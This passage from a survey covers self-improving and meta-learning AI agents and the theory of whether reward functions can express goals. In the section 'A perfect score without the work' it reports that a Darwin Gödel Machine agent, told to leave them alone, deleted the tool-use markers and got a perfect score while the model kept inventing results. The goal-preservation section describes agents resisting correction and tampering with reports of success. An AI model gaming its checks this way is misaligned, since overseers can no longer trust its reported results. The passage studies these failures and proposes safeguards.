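Learned parts have been slower to replace hand-designed ones in the learning machinery than in the features. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues, including Clune, acknowledge that most AI systems still have fixed architectures designed by people. This is consistent with Clune's forecast, since he expected hand-designed systems to do better in the near and middle term and was very uncertain which approach would reach general AI first.

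### Clune's three pillars

Clune uses the term "AI-generating algorithm" for a system that would learn to produce general AI. He thinks it needs three "pillars": learned architectures, learned learning algorithms and generated environments. All three extend the optimal reward problem, in which an outer search tried reward functions on agents in environments drawn from P and scored each agent's lifetime with F. In the first pillar the search varies the network's architecture instead of the reward, in the second it varies the learning algorithm, and the third makes P open to change as well.

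Research on the second pillar takes two main forms. In one, the learning rule is ordinary gradient descent, and the outer search looks for starting weights from which the agent can learn a new task in a few steps. In the other, the agent is a recurrent network, which has a memory because it feeds its own activity back into itself. The outer search sets the weights, and only the activity changes during the agent's life, so the agent learns entirely through a procedure that the search found. Clune and colleagues have also used an outer search to reduce forgetting. Their system learned 600 tasks in sequence, using some neurons to control how much the rest of the network learned.

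Clune considers the third pillar the hardest. An agent that plays against itself gets a steadily stronger opponent, but it will never learn to drive by playing Go. For that, somebody or something has to create new environments, including the reward that defines success in each. Clune thinks that scoring environments by how intelligent their agents become would fail even if people agreed on a measure of intelligence, because the measure would give no guidance early on. For example, selecting bacteria by their IQ test results would never lead to a human being. Measures of success can also mislead. An inventor who rewarded every small improvement in heating food would not have arrived at the microwave oven, which came from radar.

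He therefore prefers a search that keeps producing new and varied challenges without aiming for a final one. That leaves him without an F for the search that generates environments, and he calls the choice of F a wide open question.

### The Gödel machine

Sixteen years earlier, *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that may rewrite any of its own code as soon as it proves that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with a problem solver, which can be any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a proof searcher, which generates possible rewrites and proofs about them. It also starts with axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, what is known about the environment, and a utility function u. Typically u is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

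The proof searcher looks for a rewrite about which it can prove

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present code)

An agent that keeps its present code goes on searching for other rewrites, so the proof has to show that rewriting now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the utility function u and consistent axioms. A rewrite may even replace the proof searcher, and no separate program has to supervise such changes, because the proof already covers the rewrite's effect on all later ones.

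For example, Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a lifetime of 100 years that considers spending the first 10 building faster hardware. If its reward is proportional to its speed and it gets no reward while building, the new hardware must be more than 100/90, or about 1.11, times as fast to increase its total reward. The machine would have to prove this before it started building.

The machine could even rewrite u, but only after proving that the new function was better according to the old one. The designer therefore sets the initial goal without making it permanent. The original axioms determine which changes the machine can justify at first, because they determine what it can prove.

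Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the design. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove to be one. The practical limit is more severe. Zhang and colleagues think that most changes to an AI system can't in practice be proved beneficial. For instance, a tool that runs tests seems sure to help a program that writes code, but a tool designed for one program may confuse another. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) dates the first feasible versions to the arrival of agents based on language models, and the most prominent versions replace proof with testing.

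### When an agent would keep its goal

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future self still pursues it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this is true. In their model, one part of every action affects the world, and the other selects the utility function the agent will use from the next step on. In a second version, the agent can select its next policy directly. The agent can make any such change at any time, and the researchers measure its performance by its original utility function.

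They compare three ways of valuing the future. Suppose a chess program can enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. If it keeps its original function, it will average 0.5 per step. If it switches, it will stop trying to win and average 0.1 per step by the original function. With a discount factor of 0.9, 1 per step is worth 10 in total, so the values from the next step on are as follows.

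| Agent | How it values the future | Keeping its function | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whichever utility function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming it will go on acting as it now plans | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present function, taking into account how the change would affect its actions | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the replacement. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may make harmful changes by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by its original utility function, in every situation that actually arises. Bill Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that such an agent can behave optimally without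 ever changing its goal. Everitt and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it covers every optimal policy.

Omohundro's argument therefore holds for an agent that foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present goal. The Gödel machine meets both conditions by design. Everitt and colleagues point out that the realistic agent performs well almost by definition, and their model assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report a win.

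Ordinary learning, such as when Q-learning updates its table, doesn't count as self-modification here, because the agent's function from histories to actions already includes it.

This result is awkward for anyone who wants the goal to stay open to change. A realistic agent that could rewrite everything would use that freedom to keep its first goal. It would resist correction even if that goal was mistaken, like the agent that avoided the user in the rocks-and-diamonds example. If it was designed to replace its utility function as it learned more about what people wanted, it would have a reason to make itself stop learning. Assistance games avoid this problem because the robot's objective stays the same while its beliefs about θ change. A realistic agent might also remove any random exploration that lowered its expected utility.

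### Learned update rules

The second pillar has produced some of the best evidence for this view. An early example is Sutton's IDBD, which learns a step size for each weight. In 2018 Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver used a similar idea, called meta-gradients, to learn other settings of a learning rule, such as the discount factor. Let θ be the agent's weights, η the setting, and g(θ, η) the change to the weights that the rule recommends. The agent first makes the change:

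θ′ = θ + α g(θ, η)

It then measures its performance J(θ′) on further experience. The setting affected J only through the new weights, so by the chain rule

dJ/dη = α × (∂J/∂θ′) × (∂g/∂η)

Suppose there is a single weight and α = 0.1. If performance J rises by 3 for each unit increase in the weight, and each unit increase in η reduces the recommended change to the weight by 2, then dJ/dη is 0.1 × 3 × (−2) = −0.6, and the method lowers η. Computing J also requires a discount factor, which Xu and colleagues set by hand. The agent could therefore learn one discount factor, but how well it had learned was measured using another that stayed fixed.

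In 2020, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), which learns an update rule instead of tuning an existing one. A network takes in what has happened to the agent and outputs targets for the agent's policy and for a list of predictions. Nobody specifies in advance what these predictions mean, so the search can find a substitute for value estimates. The network was trained on toy problems such as small grids. Agents using the resulting rule could also learn to play Atari video games, although not as well as agents using the best hand-designed rules.

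In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh and colleagues ran the search on much harder problems. They had many agents play 57 Atari games and adjusted the shared learning rule in whichever direction improved the agents' returns. On those games, the rule outperformed the hand-designed ones they compared it with, including the rule used by MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. It also did well on sets of games that were not used in the search, and a rule discovered in 103 environments generalized even better.

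A comparison on the 57 games alone would favour the discovered rule, though researchers have also spent years developing their own rules on Atari. The results on unfamiliar games are more informative. They support Clune's prediction for the learning rule, but Oh and colleagues still chose the networks, the training games and the general form of the rule, and fixed the meaning of some predictions. They still measured success by the return. Two of the colleagues, Silver and Singh, also co-wrote *Reward is enough*, and nothing in the results conflicts with a fixed reward.

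### Generated tasks

POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, was Clune and his colleagues' first step towards the third pillar. A short list of numbers describes each obstacle course for a simulated walking robot, including how hilly it is, how wide its gaps are and how tall its tree stumps are. Each course has its own agent, which learns to cross it quickly. When an agent does well enough, POET copies its course with small changes and tests existing agents on the new version. It discards the new course if it is too hard for all of them or too easy for any of them. Otherwise, it copies the best agent to the new course, where the copy continues learning.

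POET could also move agents between courses. Clune reports that an agent often got stuck on its own course, and an agent from another course then replaced it and eventually did much better. Training on a single course with a single score would not have allowed this. But POET could vary only the numbers in its description of a course, so it could never produce a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess.

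One way to remove this limit is to let a neural network generate the training data. Clune and colleagues tried this with handwritten digits. Their generator produced images that people could not recognise, but a second network trained on them learned to read real digits four times faster than one trained on real examples. The generator was scored on how well the second network read real digits, so the method searched for better training data for a task that people had already chosen.

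DeepMind's XLand (2021) generated three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. Its agents trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, and the system adjusted which tasks they received as they improved. They could then make progress in games they had never played, such as hide-and-seek. AdA, the Adaptive Agent (2023), trained in a larger version of XLand and had a memory that lasted over several attempts. It could work out an unfamiliar task in a few minutes, about as quickly as people did, without changing its weights. People designed the building blocks of the worlds and the form goals could take, so all these agents generalised within a very large but fixed set of tasks.

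In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) want to remove more of these choices for agents that operate phone apps. They plan to hand over three jobs in stages: choosing tasks, checking results and managing memory. People do each job first, then a separate AI model does it, and finally the agent learns to do it. So far they have built only the early stages. They chose the tasks by hand, using eight for most experiments, and a simple rule keeps the most recent interactions in memory.

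Checking results has reached the second stage. A language model classifies what the agent did as a success or a failure. Its classifications matched human judgements on 90% of English and 89% of Chinese examples, all taken from existing recordings. An agent that trains against the model may discover behaviour that the model wrongly accepts, and agreement on existing recordings doesn't measure how often that happens. Beechey and colleagues point out that using a fixed model as judge limits how far the agent can improve.

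### Agents that rewrite their own code

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent, a Python program that sends requests to a language model and lets the model run commands and edit files. It then builds an archive of descendants by repeating four steps:

1. It selects a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to be chosen, and those that already have many children are less likely. Every agent keeps some chance.
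2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at a benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the copy on coding tasks. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The language model's weights never change. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The improvements included tools that could view and edit part of a file rather than the whole file, and a routine that made several attempts and used a model to choose the best one.

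On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain is the better estimate, because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be partly luck, and some improvements may suit only the tasks used in the search.

Much of the improvement carried over to new conditions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. An agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the first agent's 14.2%. An agent that evolved on Polyglot had a smaller advantage on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the first agent's 20.0%.

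Two comparisons tested the design. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, so gains in coding ability couldn't help produce later changes, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, which made it harder to recover from a bad change. With the full archive, the line leading to the best agent included two versions that scored lower than their parents, which fits Clune's argument about detours.

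The system assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (Wang et al., 2025) drops this assumption and estimates an agent's potential from the results of all its descendants. An agent that scores 35% but has descendants around 50% would then rank above one that scores 40% and has descendants around 42%. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that an agent from this search, using GPT-5, scored 57.0% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark, matching the best hand-designed agents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem.

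*Hyperagents* (2026) addresses the problem that, outside programming, getting better at a task such as reviewing essays doesn't make a system better at rewriting its own code. A hyperagent therefore combines the part that does the task with the part that writes new versions, and it can edit both, but its score still comes from the task.

### A perfect score without the work

Zhang and colleagues also used their system on a fault in the language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes claimed to have run a tool and made up the output. To detect this, they had the agent's code put special markers in the record whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2.0, with higher scores for agents that used tools throughout and never invented a result.

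In 150 rounds, two agents stood out. One scored 1.67 by improving detection and removing invented results from the text. The other scored a perfect 2.0 after two changes. It had been told to leave the markers alone, but it deleted the code that added them, so the check found nothing and the model could go on inventing results.

The false solution thus scored higher than the partial one. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that agents raised their scores in this way more often when they could see it. But the markers were in code that the agents were free to rewrite, so the agents could still change part of how they were measured.

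Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to an agent that predicts what a change will do and judges the result by its present goal. Its guarantee does not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, which makes the change first and then looks at the score. Zhang and colleagues suggest a possible safeguard: a part that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

### Whether the fixed part has only moved up a level

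Each system leaves its designers with something to fix, as the table shows.

| System | What it learned or could rewrite | What people fixed | What decides which changes survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (a design only) | All of its software, including u | The hardware, and the code and axioms it starts with | A proof of higher utility |
| Meta-gradients | Settings such as the discount factor | The form of the learning rule | Return, with a discount factor set by hand |
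| LPG and its 2025 successor | Targets for the policy and predictions | The networks, the training problems and the form of the rule | Return |
| POET | Obstacle courses and the agents that cross them | The simulator, the description of a course and the reward | Performance, and limits on how hard a course may be |
| XLand and AdA | Behaviour in many games and, for AdA, a way of adapting | The building blocks of worlds and goals | Reward in the generated games |
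| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's Python code | The language model, the archive and the selection of parents | Benchmark score, and the ability to edit code |
| Hyperagents | The code for the task and for self-improvement | The task and its evaluation | Performance on the task |

One could object that these researchers have only moved the fixed part up a level. In a formal sense this is always true, because a program that rewrites itself, together with the fixed machinery that runs it, is one larger program that never changes. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) applies this reasoning to the Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine. It treats the rewritten code as changing data, and the language model and test results as resources. If those resources are fixed, one unchanging program could reproduce everything the system does, so rewriting cannot make a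 task computable if it was uncomputable from the start. But the theory concerns only what is computable, and two programs that can compute the same things may differ enormously in how long they take.

Defenders of the view can reply that a more general fixed part constrains the agent less. If a designer fixes a method for learning the discount factor instead of setting its value, experience determines how patient the agent is. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes in Python, which can express any computable procedure, so its language rules out almost nothing. In practice, the limits are the language model's ability to propose improvements and the number the system has the resources to try.

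This reply works for the set of designs a system can reach, but not for the outer score. A broader search includes more ways to do the job and more ways to score well without doing it. Suppose one change in 100 gets a perfect score without doing the job, and no change that does the job gets a perfect score. A search that tries 10 independent changes then has about a 10% chance of ranking a false success first, and a search that tries 150 has about a 78% chance. Making the other parts more flexible therefore makes it more important that the score measures whether the job was done.

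Opening another level to change also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and parent selection fixed because their computation was limited. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and a fair test of a new selection rule needs at least one whole run. Trying 80 rules one after another, as the system tried 80 agents, would take about three years. Each further level has the same problem, because one test there requires a complete search on the level below.

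The agent could also learn the outer score, as in the last stage of Beechey and colleagues' plan, where the agent checks its own results. They want its understanding of success to improve along with its other abilities. But if the reward comes only from the agent's own verdicts, judging more leniently raises it as surely as improving at the task does.

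## Whether a single reward number can express any goal

Each of the four views depends on a number, whether a reward, a fitness score or a benchmark result. If such numbers cannot express a goal, a designer cannot give that goal to an agent in the usual way. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that rewards can express every goal. Whether he is right depends on what counts as a goal and how much of the past the reward may take into account. Most theorems on the subject are about Markov reward functions, which depend only on the latest step.

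### Goals as behaviour

Suppose the goal is one particular deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. The designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action in the current state and 0 otherwise. No other policy earns 1 on every step, unless it differs only in states the agent never reaches.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider the problem rather trivial under this definition of a goal. The designer must already know the right behaviour, and the reward does little to help compare imperfect agents. A dishwashing robot loses 1 point whether it pauses for one step or drops a plate. Since agents in complex environments seldom find the best policy, they want a reward function to rank all policies correctly.

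Even when the goal is a single policy, no Markov reward can make it the only best policy if it involves chance. Suppose a guard robot should toss a coin to choose its route, so that burglars can't predict it. If tossing the coin earns the highest possible return, each route must earn that much on its own, so a robot that always goes left does equally well.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a goal as a set of acceptable deterministic policies. A reward function expresses the set if all the acceptable policies tie for the highest return from the starting state and every other policy gets less. The paper proves that some sets have no such reward function. Its simplest example is the set of policies that take opposite actions in two states.

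Imagine a robot that moves back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, turning left or right in each. It may turn either way in the kitchen as long as it turns the other way in the hall. Let K(left) be the total discounted reward it earns in the kitchen by always turning left there, and so on. The four policies have these returns:

- Acceptable: K(left) + H(right) and K(right) + H(left)
- Unacceptable: K(left) + H(left) and K(right) + H(right)

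Both lines add up to the same total. If the two acceptable policies earn 10 each, the two unacceptable ones earn 20 between them, so no choice of rewards can put both of them below 10.

The reward would have to depend on what the robot did in the other room. A summary with the same title on DeepMind's website (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which a robot should go all the way round a grid, clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going.

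A weaker standard lets the acceptable policies earn different amounts, as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. This helps with some tasks. For example, if the robot should turn left in at least one room, a penalty for each right turn ranks the policy of turning right in both rooms last. The weaker standard doesn't help when the robot should turn opposite ways in the two rooms, for the same reason as before.

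Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a reward function or showing that none exists. For each policy, the method works out how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so requiring one policy to earn more than another gives a linear inequality, and a standard algorithm can solve all the inequalities together. The method only has to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single action.

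They ran this method on random sets of policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets. Failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The problem therefore also occurs outside contrived examples. But random sets of policies are not a sample of what people want, so these experiments don't show how often a designer would meet the problem.

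A further theorem shows that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without any one function being suitable in all of them. This matters when designers don't know which environment the agent will operate in.

### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, without mentioning policies or environments. They use distributions because an agent can rarely guarantee a particular history and can usually only make some histories more likely than others. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, it always leads to a preferable distribution.

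Bowling and colleagues' theorem uses five axioms. To state them, let A ≿ B mean that A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B that they are equally good. Let pA + (1 − p)C mean A with probability p and otherwise C. A transition t is one observation and the action that follows it, and t·A means t followed by A.

1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both. Someone offered an apple or a banana may like them equally, but must be able to compare them.
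2. Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. Someone who prefers the train to the bus and the bus to the car also prefers the train to the car.
3. Independence: A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers soup to salad still orders soup if there is a chance that the kitchen has closed and everyone will get a sandwich.
4. Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is some p for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Someone who would most like a front seat at a concert, then a back seat, then no seat, would find some gamble between a front seat and no seat exactly as good as a certain back seat.
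5. Temporal γ-indifference: for every transition t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

The fifth axiom is simplest when γ(t) is 1. A family will toss a coin to choose between the zoo and the museum, and one outing will begin with a dull bus ride. The axiom then means that the family doesn't mind which outing has the ride. In general, putting t before each of two outcomes A and B multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t). Suppose the zoo is worth 10, the museum 4 and the ride −1, with γ(t) = 0.5. With the ride first, the zoo is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4 and the museum −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the difference falls from 6 to 3.

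A person who likes variety can break this axiom. Suppose she prefers soup to salad for dinner, but prefers salad if she had soup for lunch. Having soup for lunch reverses the difference between the two dinners, which no γ between 0 and 1 can do.

The theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward function r and a discount γ for each transition such that the utility

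u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

ranks distributions over histories correctly by its expected value. The empty history has a utility of 0. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already proved in the 1940s that the first four axioms are equivalent to ranking by the expected value of some utility. Bowling and colleagues define r(t) as the utility of t alone. Applying the fifth axiom with A as the history h and B as the empty history then gives the formula.

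The discount factor is therefore part of the goal. If one clean plate is worth 10 and two in a row are worth 19, the discount for the transition from the first plate to the second must be 0.9, because 19 = 10 + 0.9 × 10. A discount below 1 gives the usual discounted return, a discount of 1 gives total or average reward, and a discount of 0 ends an episode.

If the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four axioms are enough. The designer can reward each transition by how much it adds to the utility:

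r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

When the agent adds up these rewards, everything cancels except the utility of the final history. However, these rewards can require a lot of memory. With ten possible transitions, a Markov reward function needs ten rewards and ten discounts, while a reward function of the whole history may need a separate number for each of 10²⁰ histories after twenty steps. Bowling and colleagues point out that a limited agent or observer may be unable to compute such a function. Often, though, a little memory is enough. In the two-room example, the reward only has to depend on the robot's last turn.

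### How the fifth axiom developed

Silviu Pitis began this line of work with *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). He argued that a fixed discount factor cannot represent every preference that seems rational. He justified a discount that varies with the state and action by adding three axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, simplified this with a single additional axiom, memorylessness. If a traveller can reach a station by either of two roads and then choose between two trains, memorylessness means that her preference between the trains doesn't depend on which road she took. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proved that such preferences can be represented by giving every transition a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. Under a stronger axiom, additivity,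 all the multipliers are 1, which leaves an ordinary sum of rewards.

Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom covers both results. It would be equivalent to memorylessness, given the other four axioms, if γ(t) could be any number from 0 upwards. It is equivalent to additivity if γ(t) is always 1. Limiting γ(t) to at most 1, as they do, excludes goals in which an event makes everything after it matter more. They also extended the theory to environments the agent can only partly observe.

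Bowling and colleagues' framework explains why the 2021 tasks were impossible. The task with opposite actions breaks the fifth axiom, since a right turn in the hall is better after a left turn in the kitchen but worse after a right turn there. Another task required a particular action in a state the agent would never reach. The framework excludes this task before any axiom applies, because it treats two policies that produce the same histories as equally good.

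### Goals that break an axiom

Many engineering problems have limits. Suppose a delivery robot should earn as much as possible without using, on average, more energy than its solar panel collects. It has these plans:

| Plan | Average earnings | Average energy balance | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 6 | −1 | No |
| C | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| D | 1 | 0 | Yes |

A is better than B because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot follows plan C or whichever of A and B it chose. Choosing A gives average earnings of 2.5 and an energy balance of 1.5. Choosing B gives average earnings of 4.5 and a balance of 1, which is within the limit. B is now the better choice, and this reversal violates independence.

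The goal also breaks continuity. A is better than D, and D is better than B, so continuity requires some gamble between A and B to be exactly as good as D. But any gamble with some chance of B has a negative balance, which makes it worse than D, and A for certain is better than D. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can break both axioms.

A penalty for variance fails for other reasons. In another of their examples, the agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the designer wants to maximize the average total minus λ times its variance. If the agent always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of its first reward, its total is always 1, with no variance. The second policy is better when λ is above 2. But an agent whose state doesn't include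 the first reward cannot follow that policy, and a Markov reward on those states always has a best policy that requires no memory of the past.

Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom and fix the example by adding the first reward to the state. But variance penalties also violate the independence axiom. With λ = 3, the agent prefers a certain reward of 2 to a certain reward of 1. A 50% chance of 2, and otherwise 0, has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores 1 − 3 = −2. A 50% chance of 1 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The agent therefore prefers the 50% chance of the smaller reward, which is a good reason not to use a variance penalty to express caution.

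Economists usually describe caution differently: extra reward matters less as the total grows. If value is the square root of the total, 5 for certain is worth about 2.24, and an even chance of 11 or nothing is worth about 1.66, although its average is higher. These preferences satisfy the first four axioms. But Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward function has a return equal to the square root of the original return, or to any other curved function of it, for all possible histories. If a second reward function ranks all histories in the same order, its return can only be the original return rescaled, plus a constant. Without discounting, the designer can solve the problem by keeping a running total and rewarding the change in its square root. If the total rises from 4 to 9, the reward is √9 − √4 = 1.

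Completeness fails when someone cannot compare two options. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some values, such as justice and happiness, may have no common measure. Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equally good. Suppose a person cannot decide between a career in music and one in medicine. If she found them equally good, an extra £10 a year in medicine would make her prefer it. If she still couldn't decide, no pair of numbers would describe her preference, because any increase breaks a tie between numbers. In 1962, Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory that does not assume completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences still has to act, however, so its designer would have to add a rule for choosing between options it cannot compare.

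Skalse and Abate add a kind of goal that depends on what could happen as well as what does happen. For example, a designer might want a robot to always be able to return to its starting point. In any one environment, an ordinary reward function can express this by penalising every state from which return is impossible. But the designer has to know which states those are, and a new lock on a door can change them. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial cases, no single ordinary reward function expresses such a goal in all environments. Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal excludes it, because a robot can have identical histories in two buildings even if a locked door prevents its return in only one of them.

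### Several rewards, and whether the axioms bind

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues wrote that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities. They regarded multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), arguing against relying on a single number. For risk-averse utilities, the claim by Silver and colleagues holds if the reward may depend on a running total, but not if it must be Markov in the original state.

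Skalse and Abate prove that a weighted combination is the only way to turn several rewards into one without changing the ranking of policies. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot express the goal of maximising the rewards in order of priority, maximising the lowest of them, maximising the number that reach a target, or maximising one subject to a minimum for another. Their theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, that under similar conditions a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

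Suppose a robot has ten hours to divide between helping Ann and helping Ben, and the designer wants the person who gets less to get as much as possible. The best division is then five hours each. If the reward is a weighted sum of Ann's hours and Ben's hours, no choice of weights makes this the only best division. With equal weights, every division scores the same, including ten hours for Ann and none for Ben, and with unequal weights, the highest-scoring division gives all ten hours to one person.

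Several rewards can express more goals than one can, provided they are not combined into a weighted sum. For the robot in two rooms, one reward could count left turns and another could count right turns, and a policy would be acceptable if both counts reached one per round. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), Miura proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of Markov rewards that characterises it. Agents can also learn to pursue such goals. Skalse and Abate suggest that if the rule for combining the expected returns is smooth, an agent could adjust its parameters in whichever direction improves the combined score.

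Bowling and colleagues reply that these goals gain their extra range by breaking at least one axiom. How much this matters depends on the axiom. The delivery robot example supports the independence axiom. Before the coin toss, the robot plans to follow B if it has to use its own plan. If the toss then requires its own plan, the surplus energy from C is no longer available and B breaks the limit, so a robot that reconsiders will switch to A. Its average earnings fall from 4.5 to 2.5. In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues discuss a further axiom to rule out such reversals. It requires that preferences after an event not depend on what might have happened instead. However, if the designer cares about the average over a large fleet, the robot should keep to its original plan, because the robots whose toss went the other way will have the surplus.

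Many people break independence when they choose for themselves. In an example the economist Maurice Allais gave in 1953, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so by independence the preference should stay the same. Bowling and colleagues answer such evidence by distinguishing how people express a goal from how they behave when pursuing it. That is a good answer if people who see the inconsistency want to correct it, but it doesn't help with people who understand the axiom and reject it.

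Fairness is a harder case. A parent with one treat and two children may not mind which child gets it, but still prefer to toss a coin. The independence axiom implies that the toss is no better than giving the treat to one child. A defender of the axiom can say that a treat won in a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat given without one. A reward function can then distinguish the two if the history records the toss. This preserves the axiom, but the axiom then rules out fewer preferences, because a defender can redescribe the outcomes whenever a preference appears to break it.

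Continuity seems less compelling as a requirement, because it rules out absolute priorities, and people often speak of having them. But a robot that put safety strictly before everything else would accept any delay to reduce the risk of injury by one in a billion. Its other objectives would matter only when two plans were exactly equally safe. Most designers probably want something closer to a large finite penalty for injury.

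Training with several rewards may help even when a single reward could express the goal. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer health questions, using scores for accuracy, completeness, following instructions, context awareness and communication. Training on one kind of score at a time, rather than on a fixed weighted average, raised the overall score from 0.556 to 0.576 for their smallest model and from 0.762 to 0.788 for the largest. Averaging also made the scores of different answers to the same question more alike, which Lan and colleagues think weakens the learning signal. Because they compared the methods by a single overall score, their results are evidence about how to train a model, not about what a single number can express.

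### The designer's goals and the agent's

The theorem so far assumes that the agent can compute the reward from its own observations. But a designer may care about things the agent cannot observe. For example, they might want a kitchen robot to keep the room free of unpleasant smells even though the robot cannot smell.

Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by applying the axioms to histories of the designer's observations. The designer, or a machine acting for them, computes the reward and sends it to the agent. The kitchen robot would then learn about smells only from its reward. The designer's records can also contain information that makes a Markov reward possible, such as a running total or the robot's last turn. Preferences that break the fifth axiom on the agent's observations may therefore satisfy it on the designer's.

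This makes more goals expressible, but the agent may still be unable to achieve them. In the example with variance, a designer who recorded the first reward could give a bonus for a total of exactly 1. An agent that couldn't remember its first reward would get the bonus only half the time.

Bowling and colleagues also have the designer discount the rewards before sending them, so the agent needs no separate signal for the discount. With a discount factor of 0.9, a clean plate worth 10 at the start would earn about 0.0003 after 100 steps. The designer would still value the plates equally, but an agent that treated these rewards as undiscounted could see the same action earn less and less.

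Designers of assistance games also assume that a reward function can express a person's goal. If the goal is to have a choice made fairly, or to keep an option open, the correct reward function may not be among the candidates. Skalse and Abate make the same point about methods that learn a reward from people's choices. Most of these methods fit a single Markov reward function, even if no such function can express those people's preferences.

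### Reward as one language for goals

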